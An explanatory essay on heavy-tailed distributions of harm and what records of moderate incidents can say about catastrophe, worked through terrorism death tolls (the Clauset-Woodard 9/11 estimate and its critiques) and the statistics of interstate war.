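# Heavy-Tailed Harm and What a Record of Past Incidents Can Say About Catastrophe

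## What a heavy tail is and why it hides from the record

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare, but much less rare than in a bell curve. When the values measure harm, such as deaths in an attack or money lost by a bank, a handful of events can account for most of the total. This matters when a technology has produced years of moderate incidents and someone has to estimate the chance of its first catastrophe. Regulators have faced some version of this problem with nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants and banks, and they now face it with artificial intelligence.

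The average harm per year is a good measure of a danger, and the worst event so far is a rough guide to the worst that can happen, if harm behaves like the many quantities that *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (Sornette, 2007) calls "mild". Its example is human height: the chance of meeting someone twice one's own height is essentially zero. Its example of a "wild" quantity is wealth, since plenty of people are twice as rich as any given person and some are a hundred times as rich. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman) gives figures for a similar contrast. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Someone who measured a thousand men would therefore have a fair idea of the tallest man alive, but might visit a thousand random towns and have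 no idea that New York was possible.

Harm from accidents, attacks and wars often looks more like the towns.

### Frequency and severity

Severity is how much harm one event does, in a stated unit such as deaths, dollars or records exposed. Frequency is how many events occur per year or per unit of activity. Exposure is the amount of activity, measured for example in reactor-years, flights or queries to an AI system. Ten crashes in a thousand flights is a rate 1,000 times higher than ten crashes in a million flights, though the count is the same. Most records also have a threshold, a severity above which analysts trust the record or fit the tail. They leave out events below it because small events go unreported and a curve that fits the large events often fails for the small ones.

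Insurers have a standard way of putting frequency and severity together. As Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, sets it out for banks, the total loss in a year is a sum with a random number of terms:

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here N is the number of events that year and each X is the severity of one event. If the severities all come from one distribution, independently of each other and of N, then the expected total loss is the expected number of events times the expected severity. Halving the expected number of events therefore halves the expected total loss, which is a decent reason to count events.

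The yearly total can vary widely around that expectation. When events arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the variance of the yearly total is λ times the average of the *squared* severity, and squaring gives the largest events enormous weight. Two years with forty incidents each can differ a thousandfold in harm. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates where a bad total comes from with two independent draws that add up to an unusually large number. If the draws come from a bell curve, each most likely contributed about half, whereas if they come from a heavy-tailed distribution, one of them most likely contributed nearly everything.

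Forecasting future years from past ones also requires assuming stationarity, meaning that the process producing events stays the same over the period studied and the period forecast. The calculations in the next few pages assume stationarity because the difficulties arise even when it holds.

### The exceedance curve and the tail index

The most useful picture of severity is the exceedance curve. For each severity x, it gives the share of events larger than x. With a heavy tail, this share falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. The best-known heavy tail is the power law, or Pareto tail, for which the share of events above x, among all those above a threshold u, is

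P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, one event in 100 is more than ten times the threshold. With α = 0.7, one event in five is more than ten times the threshold, and one in 25 is more than a hundred times the threshold.

An exponential distribution can match the power law with α = 2 at ten times the threshold, with one event in 100 above that size. Above a hundred times the threshold, the power law still has one event in 10,000, while the exponential has about one in 10²².

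Authors write the exponent in different ways, which causes much confusion. Newman uses the exponent of the density (the height of the curve at x rather than the area beyond it), which is α + 1. Specialists in extreme values use a shape parameter ξ, which is 1/α.

The tail index also governs how severe the worst event in a record is likely to be. Newman gives a quick argument that the largest of n events sits roughly where the exceedance curve has dropped to 1/n, because one event in n should exceed that severity. Setting (u/x)^α equal to 1/n and solving for x gives u times n^(1/α). The table shows the resulting severities as multiples of the threshold.

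| Tail index α | Events above 10 times the threshold | Mean severity | Typical largest of 100 events | Typical largest of 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 5 | 22 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 13 | 11 | 66 | 4,300 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 5 | infinite | 720 | 520,000 |

At α = 0.7, a record with a hundred times as many events has a worst case about 700 times worse, even though the underlying danger is the same. So the worst event to date mostly reflects how long people have been watching. Taleb gives the example of a town that builds its levees to the height of the worst past flood. That flood was higher than every flood before it, so a town that had followed the same rule a year earlier would have been flooded.

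### What an infinite mean amounts to

When α is 2 or less, the variance of a power law is infinite, and when α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. Infinite values seem impossible for real harms, because an accident can't kill more people than are alive. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) begins with the same puzzle about money, since the world has a finite amount of it. Any record of past harms has a finite average, because it is a finite list of finite numbers.

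The average of a set of height measurements settles after a few dozen, but a power law with α of 1 or less has an infinite mean, so its average never settles, however long the record grows. It stays steady for a while, then jumps when an event outweighs much of what came before, and the jumps do not die away. Newman concludes that the average of one batch of data is not a reliable guide to the next batch. When α is between 1 and 2, the average eventually settles, but slowly, and the usual margin of error is of little use because it depends on a standard deviation whose true value is infinite.

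Capping the curve at the largest harm that is physically possible makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on where the analyst puts the cap. If α = 0.7 and every event beyond a million times the threshold is counted as exactly that size, the mean is about 208 times the threshold, and each further tenfold rise in the cap roughly doubles it. A list of moderate events contains no information about where the cap should be. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) lists capping among the ordinary ways to avoid an infinite mean, and makes the fair point that nobody can be certain any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. Chen and Wang warn that corrections such as capping can give varying or even misleading results.

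### What a hundred events leave out

The record can be misleading even when the mean is finite. A power law with α above 1 has a mean of α/(α − 1) times the threshold, so when α = 1.1 the mean is 11 times the threshold.

About two-thirds of that 11 comes from the largest 1 percent of events. Newman derives a formula for the share of the expected total that the top fraction p of events supplies, which in terms of the tail index is p^((α − 1)/α). For the top 1 percent, with α = 1.1, the share is about 66 percent. The one-in-100 event, the smallest in this group, is also about 66 times the threshold. The two figures match because the share equals that multiple divided by 100.

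A record of exactly 100 events contains, on average, one event more than 66 times the threshold, and there is a 37 percent chance that it contains none. Even when a record has one such event, its average is usually below the true average. Half of all events this large are smaller than about 124 times the threshold, but the mean for the whole group is about 724 times because a very few are gigantic. If the record's one large event is of median size, the average over the whole record is about 5 times the threshold, less than half of the true 11. This happens even when the record has no errors, because most of the expected loss comes from events that a list of this length seldom includes.

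More data would help, but estimating the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution can require more observations than any industry has accidents. Taleb compares how many observations different distributions require for the same accuracy. A bell curve requires 30. A comparable one-sided heavy-tailed distribution requires 737 if its tail index is 1.5, about 1.9 million if it is 1.25, and at least a hundred billion if it follows the "80/20" pattern often quoted for wealth.

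Taleb recommends a partial workaround: estimate α from the shape of the data and calculate the mean from α, instead of averaging the losses. This makes better use of the moderate events, but it assumes that the same curve continues past the largest recorded loss, and the result is sensitive to small errors in α when α is near 1. Newman gives the standard error of the estimate, which in these terms is α divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 events and an estimate of 1.1, the standard error is 0.11, so a range of one standard error either side runs from 0.99 to 1.21. The mean is infinite at 0.99 and under six times the threshold at 1.21.

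### A power law and a lognormal that look alike

The assumption that the curve continues can be wrong. The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It is also heavy-tailed and can look very like a power law over a limited range, but it falls faster further out.

We can compare a power law with α = 1 and a threshold of 1 against a lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1.40, counting only the lognormal's values above 1. The natural logarithms of the full lognormal's values form a bell curve, with μ as its centre and σ as its width.

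| Severity | Share of events above it, power law | Share of events above it, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 0.00008% |

Under the power law, each tenfold increase in severity makes events ten times rarer. Under the lognormal, the first tenfold increase makes them ten times rarer, the second a further hundred times, and the third more than a thousand times again. If the activity produces 100 events above the threshold each year, the power law implies an event above 1,000 about once a decade, while the lognormal implies one about every 12,000 years.

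A hundred observations are a poor basis for choosing between the power law and the lognormal. Under both curves, the expected number of events above 10 is about ten. Above 100, it is one under the power law and a tenth of one under the lognormal, but a record from the power law will have no events there more than a third of the time. The curves also differ somewhat at lower severities, so a lucky analyst may see a hint, but one who has to estimate the parameters from the same hundred events will often be unable to decide. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and tested whether a power law was a plausible fit to each. With samples of 100 or fewer, their test typically could not reject the power law for any of the three. With larger samples, it could reject it for the lognormal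 and exponential data. They add that conclusions from different fitted curves "can differ enormously" when extrapolated far into the tail, even where the curves are indistinguishable within the data.

None of this justifies assuming a power law. Perline (2005), in *Strong, Weak and False Inverse Power Laws*, argues that many famous examples aren't power laws, and that people found them by looking only at the largest values. In one case, economists had published the 1954 capacities of the ten largest North American steel plants, which fitted a power law well, and others reused those ten as a textbook illustration. When Perline included the remaining 75 plants, the power law no longer fitted, but a lognormal fitted nearly the whole set. A high threshold excludes the smaller observations needed to distinguish the two curves, and a list of newsworthy incidents inherently has a high threshold.

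Taleb points out that a single enormous event can rule out a thin tail, but no number of moderate events can rule out a heavy one unless we understand the process that generates them. A record with no enormous events is therefore weaker evidence for a thin tail than one such event would be against it.

### What a quiet record can rule out

A record with no catastrophes is still some evidence that they are rare. Suppose catastrophes of a given size arrive at random at a steady rate of r a year. The chance of none in n years is e^(−rn), which drops to 5 percent when rn reaches about 3. So after n years without one, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

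Thirty years without a catastrophe are therefore consistent with a rate as high as one every ten years. Lowering that bound to one every thousand years takes three thousand years without a catastrophe. A hundred plants that each run for thirty years without one can supply that record, provided the plants are alike and no common cause can make them fail together.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate. People who would rather wait for evidence of harm can fairly point out that a true rate of zero fits the same record just as well. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that treating 3/n as the actual frequency can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

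Calendar years can also be the wrong unit. If use of a technology doubles every year, the coming year will bring about as much activity as all earlier years combined. Ten years without a catastrophe then give an upper bound of 0.3 catastrophes for next year if we count by years, but about three if we count by activity and assume the risk per unit of activity stays constant.

### Three separate problems

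A record of moderate incidents might fail to reveal a catastrophe for several reasons, which are easy to confuse but call for different remedies.

Every problem in the worked examples comes from having too little data. The process is fixed and catastrophes follow the same distribution as small events, but the record is too short to show the shape of the distribution's tail. Collecting data for longer helps, as does pooling records across companies or countries. Better statistics also help, up to a point.

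A changing process is harder, because waiting may not help. Imagine a technology with thirty catastrophe-free years whose makers replaced its core design three years ago. The upper bound on the yearly rate of catastrophe is one in ten if all thirty years count, but one a year if only the last three do. The new design may well be safer, in which case the old record overstates the danger. The analyst has to decide how much of the past to keep, and keeping less of it brings back the shortage of data. That decision depends on knowledge of the technology, because incident counts alone will rarely settle it.

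Some catastrophes come from a different process than the small events. Fitting a power law to the whole record implies that a disaster is a small event that kept growing. Sornette calls the exceptions dragon kings, extreme events that are larger than the rest of the distribution predicts because a different mechanism produced them. The "king" refers to countries where wealth follows a power law except for the royal family, whose fortune is many times what the curve predicts. *Dragon-kings* (2012) attributes such events to amplifying mechanisms that are not fully active in ordinary ones. A larger sample of ordinary events would improve the estimate of the ordinary curve but leave the frequency of dragon kings unknown.

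How often this happens is debatable. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) presents evidence from six systems but acknowledges that there is no single method for diagnosing a dragon king. With only one or two extreme events, it can be hard to tell a separate mechanism from bad luck on the ordinary curve. But if a distinct mechanism has to build up before the extreme event, the pattern of small events beforehand may give some warning, so it can help to study how the small events unfold as well as how large they were.

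## Terrorist attacks: fitting a tail to the record that contains 9/11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times the toll of any other attack in the RAND-MIPT database, a worldwide catalogue of terrorism from the RAND Corporation and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. The event is an obvious candidate for a dragon king, but it might also fit the pattern of the thousands of smaller attacks. To try to decide between the two, Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used all the other attacks to estimate the chance of at least one that large between 1968 and 2007, and put it at 11 to 35 percent.

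### A version that fits on paper

The database lists 13,274 deadly attacks in those forty years. Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 before fitting anything, so that the event in question could not influence the curve. The largest attack left was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, with about 500 deaths. They set the threshold at 10 deaths, which 994 attacks reached, and above it a power law with a tail index of 1.4 fitted well. (They report the density exponent, 2.4.)

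An attack that reaches the threshold then has a chance of (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600, of being as deadly as 9/11. With 994 such attacks, the expected number of attacks that deadly is 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 percent, so its occurrence is not very surprising.

But the answer is sensitive to the tail index. It is 49 percent with an index of 1.3 and 20 percent with 1.5. The reported margin on the index is 0.1 either way, so it matters a great deal how the 1.4 and the threshold of 10 were obtained.

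### How to fit the tail

A power law gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but a lognormal can look just as straight. For a long time, researchers concluded that their data followed a power law because the plot looked roughly straight. Fitting the line by ordinary regression can also give a badly wrong slope. Clauset and colleagues tried it on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5. Regression on a histogram gave an index of about 0.5, with a quoted error of 0.1. That estimate implies an infinite mean when the true mean is finite, and an analyst could not have detected the mistake from the regression output.

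Their alternative, which Clauset and Woodard used, has four steps.

**Choose the threshold.** The analyst tries each possible threshold in turn, fits a power law to the events at or above it, and measures the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the fit and the data:

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|

S(x) is the share of those events with severity up to x, and P(x) is the share that the fitted curve predicts. D is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and the analyst keeps the threshold with the smallest D. The match is worse if the threshold is too low, because it includes events that follow some other curve, or too high, because so few events remain that random scatter distorts the match.

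**Estimate the tail index.** Maximum likelihood means choosing the α that makes the recorded severities most probable. For n events above a threshold u, this gives Hill's estimator:

α̂ = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

The estimate is one divided by the average logarithm of the ratio of severity to threshold. The logarithm reduces the influence of huge events. An attack with 2,749 deaths adds 5.6 to the sum of logarithms, about the same as eight attacks with 20 deaths each. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the many moderate events, so it is fairly stable but contains little information about the far tail.

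The formula assumes that severity can take any value, but death counts are whole numbers. This mismatch causes large errors at low thresholds. On whole-number data with a true index of 1.5 and a threshold of 1, the formula gave about 3.5. Replacing u with u − ½ reduces the error to about 1 percent when the threshold is 6 or more. Clauset and Woodard used an exact version for whole numbers.

The third step tests how well the power law fits, since the first two steps return an answer for any data. A computer generates a few thousand artificial records of the same length as the real one. It draws severities above the threshold from the fitted power law and copies those below it at random from real events below the threshold. The analyst then repeats the first two steps on each artificial record and measures the record's distance from its own best fit. Without this refitting, the real record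 would look better than it should, because a curve lies closer to the data it was fitted to. The p-value is the share of artificial records that fit worse than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

For terrorism p was 0.40, so the real record fitted better than 40 percent of records drawn from a power law. Passing this test does not establish that a record follows a power law. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 well-known candidates and 17 passed, but they found the overall case truly convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*.

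The last step is a likelihood ratio test, which compares the power law with a rival distribution fitted to the same tail. The analyst calculates how probable the data are under each distribution and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A positive value favours the power law and a negative one favours the rival, but the analyst needs a second p-value to judge whether the sign could be due to chance.

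On an earlier version of the terrorism data, with 9,101 attacks, the power law fit clearly better than the exponential. The lognormal fit very slightly better than the power law (p = 0.78). The stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law, fit slightly worse (p = 0.44). Neither difference from the power law is statistically significant. The data favoured a heavy tail over a thin one but were not enough to distinguish among the three heavy-tailed distributions.

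### Why the answer runs from 11 to 35 percent

Clauset and Woodard therefore kept all three curves. They used a bootstrap to account for chance in which attacks occurred. They drew attacks at random from the record, putting each one back, until they had a new list as long as the original, with some attacks appearing several times and others not at all. They refitted the curve to the new list, calculated the chance of a 9/11-sized attack, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The average of the results is their estimate, and the spread gives a 90 percent interval.

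| Database and curve | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RAND-MIPT, lognormal, threshold 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
| RAND-MIPT, stretched exponential, threshold 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| RAND-MIPT, power law, threshold 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| RAND-MIPT, power law, threshold chosen afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Global Terrorism Database, power law, threshold chosen afresh each time | 53% | 12–85% |

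The published range of 11 to 35 percent covers only the central estimates from the first database. With their intervals included, the range from that database alone is 6 to 67 percent.

Part of the spread comes from the choice of curve, which changes the answer by a factor of three. The choice of threshold also adds to the spread. When the computer chose the threshold separately for each list, it chose 9 or 10 deaths for about half the lists and 4 or 5 for 15 percent. The lists with the lower thresholds had a heavier tail, with an index of about 1.2.

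The Global Terrorism Database uses a broader definition of terrorism than RAND-MIPT, so it includes, for example, a 1994 massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda that RAND-MIPT leaves out. It also has suspiciously many death tolls of exactly 10, 20, 100 or 200, presumably because people rounded them. The power law failed the test of fit on this database, and Clauset and Woodard suggest that rounding may be the reason. If so, the failure reflects how people report deaths more than how attacks vary in size.

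They count an event as statistically unlikely only if its probability is below 1 percent, and all of these estimates are well above that. Their most interesting check uses only attacks from before 1998, when the database covered mainly international terrorism. The fitted tail index is about 0.9, which gives a 48 percent chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack. This is good evidence that a record of smaller events can show that a larger one is plausible. An analyst with the same data and method in 1998 would have had no grounds for calling an attack on that scale far-fetched.

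Forecasting is harder because it also requires a guess about how often attacks will occur. The number of deadly attacks a year rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4 to 12 percent chance of another 9/11-sized attack at 400 attacks a year, 19 to 46 percent at 2,000, and 64 to 94 percent at 10,000. At 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without such an attack is the more likely outcome under all three curves, so a quiet decade would provide little evidence for choosing among them.

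### The same method with fifty events

Few fields have 994 events above a useful threshold. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 tail events for a reliable estimate of the tail index, but in their tests they needed about 1,000 to locate the threshold well.

Suppose an industry has 50 accidents above its threshold and Hill's estimator gives α = 1. The standard error is 1/√50, or about 0.14, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.72 to 1.28. As in the earlier example with 100 events, the interval includes values above and below 1, so the analyst can't determine from the data whether the mean is finite.

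The chance that an accident above the threshold exceeds 1,000 times the threshold is 1,000^(−α). At the estimated α, this is 1 in 1,000. Across the interval, it runs from about 1 in 150 to about 1 in 6,800, a 46-fold range. If the industry has ten accidents above the threshold each year, it would expect one this large every 15 years at one end of the interval and every 680 years at the other. This assumes that the tail is a power law, that the threshold is right, and that the accidents are independent. An analyst who is unsure of any of these should consider a wider range.

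### Which attacks belong on the same curve

The journal that published the terrorism estimate printed six commentaries with it, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several criticised the threshold. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, the more flexible curve that specialists in extreme values normally use, to the same data without 9/11.

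| Threshold, deaths | Attacks above it | Tail index | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 50 | 102 | 2.9 | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | no power-law tail | about 0% |

A standard graphical check suggested that a threshold of 10 was too low and that 100 was clearly high enough. With a threshold of 100, 9/11 is an outlier after all. They ask, "Are there really 853 events that are comparable to 9/11?" and compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most of the wet days but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. Data on thunderstorms are therefore a doubtful guide to the worst floods.

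Mohler (2013) found a related weakness in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Far out in the tail, both S(x) and P(x) are close to 1, so the gap between them is small even when the fit there is poor. The method can therefore choose a threshold that fits mid-sized attacks well but the largest ones poorly. For example, Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37 percent chance of a 9/11-sized attack from bombings alone. When Mohler let the slope change at 80 deaths, the estimate fell to about 4 percent.

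These are serious objections, but the low figures also have problems. Mohler chose the threshold of 80 by eye, and admits that the 43 bombings beyond it may be too few to estimate a tail. Reich and Porter got their near-zero figure from 33 attacks, after removing the deadliest one. Removing the largest event always makes a tail look lighter, especially when few events remain. Reich and Porter also note that the plain power law is much less sensitive to the threshold than their own curve.

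In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argue for a simple model because flexible curves can easily overfit when a high threshold leaves little data, and because the power law was the only candidate with published mechanisms to explain why attacks would follow it. But they concede that statisticians have no clear way to choose between fits with different thresholds, since each threshold leaves a different set of data. An analyst can therefore pick a threshold to get a particular answer. For attacks in rich countries, the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized event was 3 percent with the threshold selected by the fitting method and 22 percent with the threshold fixed at 10.

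Another difficulty is that the record pools many kinds of attack. Gill (2013) thinks the two clusters of preferred thresholds, around 5 and 10, may reflect two or more eras of terrorism. The groups that dominated Western Europe in the 1970s have gone, and others have appeared elsewhere. Mohler points out that if 994 attacks follow a power law with an index of 1.4, there is a 5 percent chance that the worst of them kills more than about 12,000 people. Mohler also asks whether attacks with knives or guns could ever kill that many. If not, they don't belong on the same curve as attacks that could.

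Attacks also come in clusters, as earthquakes do. Schoenberg (2013) notes that it can be hard to say where one attack ends and the next begins, which affects both the number of events and their severity. Clustering in time mainly makes forecasts of frequency less reliable. If severities cluster too, so that one massacre makes another more likely, then 994 attacks contain less information than 994 independent ones, and the usual standard error is too small. Schoenberg recommends testing for this, and adds that a good power-law fit does not show that the attacks are independent.

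White (2013) gives a simple example of how a forecast can fail when the underlying process changes. Assassins killed three of the ten American presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. In 1864, just before the assassinations began, someone relying on past experience would have expected none. In 1902, they would have expected about five more during the twentieth century, but there was only one.

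Even the intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran the method's original code on artificial records with a known probability of catastrophe. In four of six set-ups, the 90 percent intervals contained the true probability about as often as they should. In the other two, they did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time. The 71 percent result came from a set-up where the data only approximately followed a power law, which is probably more realistic than a perfect one, and the method chose its own threshold. In that set-up, the method tended to set the threshold too low and make the tail too heavy.

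### The dispute over strict tests

Researchers have had a much larger argument about how much an approximate power law matters in networks. Many believed that most real networks are "scale-free", meaning that the number of connections per node follows a power law. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the four-step procedure to 928 network data sets. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48 percent of them and worse in 12 percent, and the test was inconclusive in the remaining 40 percent. Even the thin-tailed exponential fitted better than the power law in 41 percent and worse in 33 percent. Only 4 percent of the data sets met the strictest standard for a scale-free network. Evidently, people who had never tested the alternatives had been seeing power laws in many networks where another curve fitted as well or better.

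Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, reply that this sets the wrong standard. Real processes are messy, and even some of the best-known theoretical models of network growth produce only approximate power laws. Statisticians who study extremes therefore use a broader definition:

P(X > x) = ℓ(x) · x^(−α)

Here ℓ(x) is a "slowly varying" function, meaning that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed t. Constants and logarithms are both examples. The curve can have any shape over small and moderate values, provided that it eventually declines at the right rate. With enough data, a strict test for an exact power law will reject many such distributions because of their shape at moderate values, even though their extreme tails behave like a power law.

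Voitalov and colleagues used Hill's estimator and two others, all of which approach the true α as data accumulate, whatever ℓ is. They called a network power-law if all three estimates of the tail index were below 4, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. In their collection, 49 percent of the undirected networks qualified. The two teams defined a power law differently and studied different collections, so both can be right about what they measured.

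Voitalov and colleagues point out that no test on a finite sample can show whether a distribution meets the broader definition. They construct two examples. In one, values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, except that 2 in every 10,000 come from a power law with a tail index of 1. Until a sample has well over 5,000 values, it will probably look as though nothing above 2 is possible. In the other, the distribution follows a power law with the same index up to around 500 and then falls off exponentially. Samples of fewer than about 500 values look like a pure power law, and only much larger ones show that the heavy tail stops.

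The first example is more worrying for someone with a list of past disasters, because an accurate record of a process with an infinite mean could consist of thousands of mild events. The second example should worry anyone who extends a fitted power law to casualties in the millions.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, describes one side as interested in the finite networks that exist and the other in what those networks would become if they grew forever. Strict tests can rule out particular curves over the range of the data and show when the data are too few to choose between curves. The extreme-value estimators can recover the tail index without assuming an exact curve, but only if the tail is of the right kind and the sample is large enough, and nobody can tell from the sample how large it must be.

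Someone planning for terrorism needs to know about attacks perhaps five or ten times deadlier than any so far. Attacks of that size are too large for a strict test to check, but well short of infinity. Better statistics will not fill that gap. Filling it requires some knowledge of how attacks happen, such as a mechanism that produces both small and large attacks, or a limit on how many people a given weapon can kill.

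## Wars: how long a peace must last before it is evidence

Lewis Fry Richardson collected data on what he called "deadly quarrels", from single murders to world wars. Their death tolls span seven orders of magnitude, and he found that two power laws described them well. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives his exponents, which convert to a tail index of about 1.4 for quarrels with up to 1,000 deaths and about 0.5 for larger ones. With an index of 0.5, the mean death toll is infinite, and one in ten of the larger quarrels kills more than 100,000 people.

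Richardson also argued that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. If so, long periods of peace can happen by chance. He thought the fluctuations in his record, which ended in 1945, "might be merely random". The great powers have not fought another world war since then, and researchers still disagree about whether this is also due to chance.

### The argument over the long peace

The historian John Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker gave them a chapter in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, in which he argues that many kinds of violence have declined.

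*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. If such wars arrive at random, the chance of a gap of at least sixty years is e^(−60/93), or 52 percent.

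The average wait of 93 years may be too long for the present. The world had fewer than 400 million people for more than half of the period, so a war was much less likely to kill 5 million. When Cirillo and Taleb scale every death toll to the population of 2015, the average wait drops to 35 years and the chance of sixty years without such a war drops to 18 percent. Neither figure establishes a change in violence. Cirillo and Taleb write that the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence", which is more careful than their later remark that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years.

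Mershon Center's *An End to War?* describes a simpler calculation by Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University. He counted about two "systemic" wars a century over five centuries, or a 2 percent chance each year, and concluded that the world would need 150 years without one to establish a trend. This is the rule of three again, since 3/0.02 is 150. If the yearly chance had stayed at 2 percent, there would still be a 20 percent chance of eighty years without such a war.

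### Replaying two centuries of wars

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested Richardson's model on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, a standard academic catalogue of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Battle deaths exclude civilians, so the catalogue lists 16.6 million deaths for the Second World War, compared with 73 million in Cirillo and Taleb's list.

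*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fits a power law to war deaths with the same method used for terrorism. The fitted power law starts at 7,061 deaths, a threshold that 51 wars reached, and its tail index is 0.53 ± 0.07. It passed the test of fit easily (p = 0.78). A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate (p = 0.13).

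Clauset then simulated histories in which the danger never changes. Each keeps the real starting dates of the 95 wars but draws each war's death toll at random from the 95 real ones, with repeats allowed. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real record has 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years.

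Of the simulated histories, 62 percent contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, and 11 percent contained a burst as bad as 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars in 27 years. So an unchanging process could plausibly have produced both the peace and the burst of wars before it. That process would have a 43 percent chance of producing a war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

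To find out how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence, Clauset extended the simulations past 2003 and compared them with a future in which large wars kept occurring every 12.8 years. The peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before 95 percent of the simulated histories had more large wars than that future. Even if large wars had stopped completely in 2003, the peace would reach that threshold only a few decades sooner.

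### A weak test can miss a real change

At the pre-1940 rate, we would expect about ten large wars in 64 years. If the danger had halved in 1940, we would expect about five, which matches the record.

If an analyst had picked 1940 in advance and counted large wars from then on, four or fewer would have been enough to reject the pre-1940 rate by the usual 5 percent standard. But if the rate had halved, the chance of so few would be only about 40 percent, so the test would miss a halving more often than it detected one. The actual count was five. The chance of five or fewer is about 5 percent at the pre-1940 rate and about 15 percent at the average rate for the whole record. Both are far below Clauset's 62 percent, because his figure covers a quiet stretch at any time in the two centuries. Clauset's test is fairer if people noticed the peace first and chose 1940 afterwards, but too strict if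 they had good reason to expect a change at that date.

Clauset accepts that 95 wars provide only a weak test. He claims only that any change since 1945 "cannot have been a dramatic shift", and even that conclusion depends on the method used. Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician writing for the University of Oslo, searched the same 51 wars for the date that best divided them and got 1965. The tail index was 0.45 before and 0.93 after (p = 0.007). If these estimates are right, the chance that a war above the threshold reaches a million battle deaths fell from about 1 in 9 to 1 in 100. But the p-value overstates the evidence because it treats 1965 as a date chosen beforehand, and only 14 of the wars came after it. A broader test for any change at all was not statistically significant. Fagan and colleagues, using a method that assumes no particular curve, found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others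 near the 1830s and 1994.

The catalogue may hide a decline. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel note in *After the Hemoclysm* that for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries it includes only wars between powers that Britain or France recognised as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the colonial era look more peaceful than it was. Using Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that wars began much less often after 1950. This is probably the best evidence that wars have become less frequent. However, Project Mars covers only conventional wars, and earlier studies of many of the same wars had already suggested 1950 as the date to test.

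Whether war seems to have declined also depends on whether deaths are divided by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a decline only after dividing. Dividing makes sense for estimating the average person's risk of dying in battle. But world population grew about sevenfold between 1800 and 2010, so wars that stayed the same size would appear to shrink by a factor of about seven.

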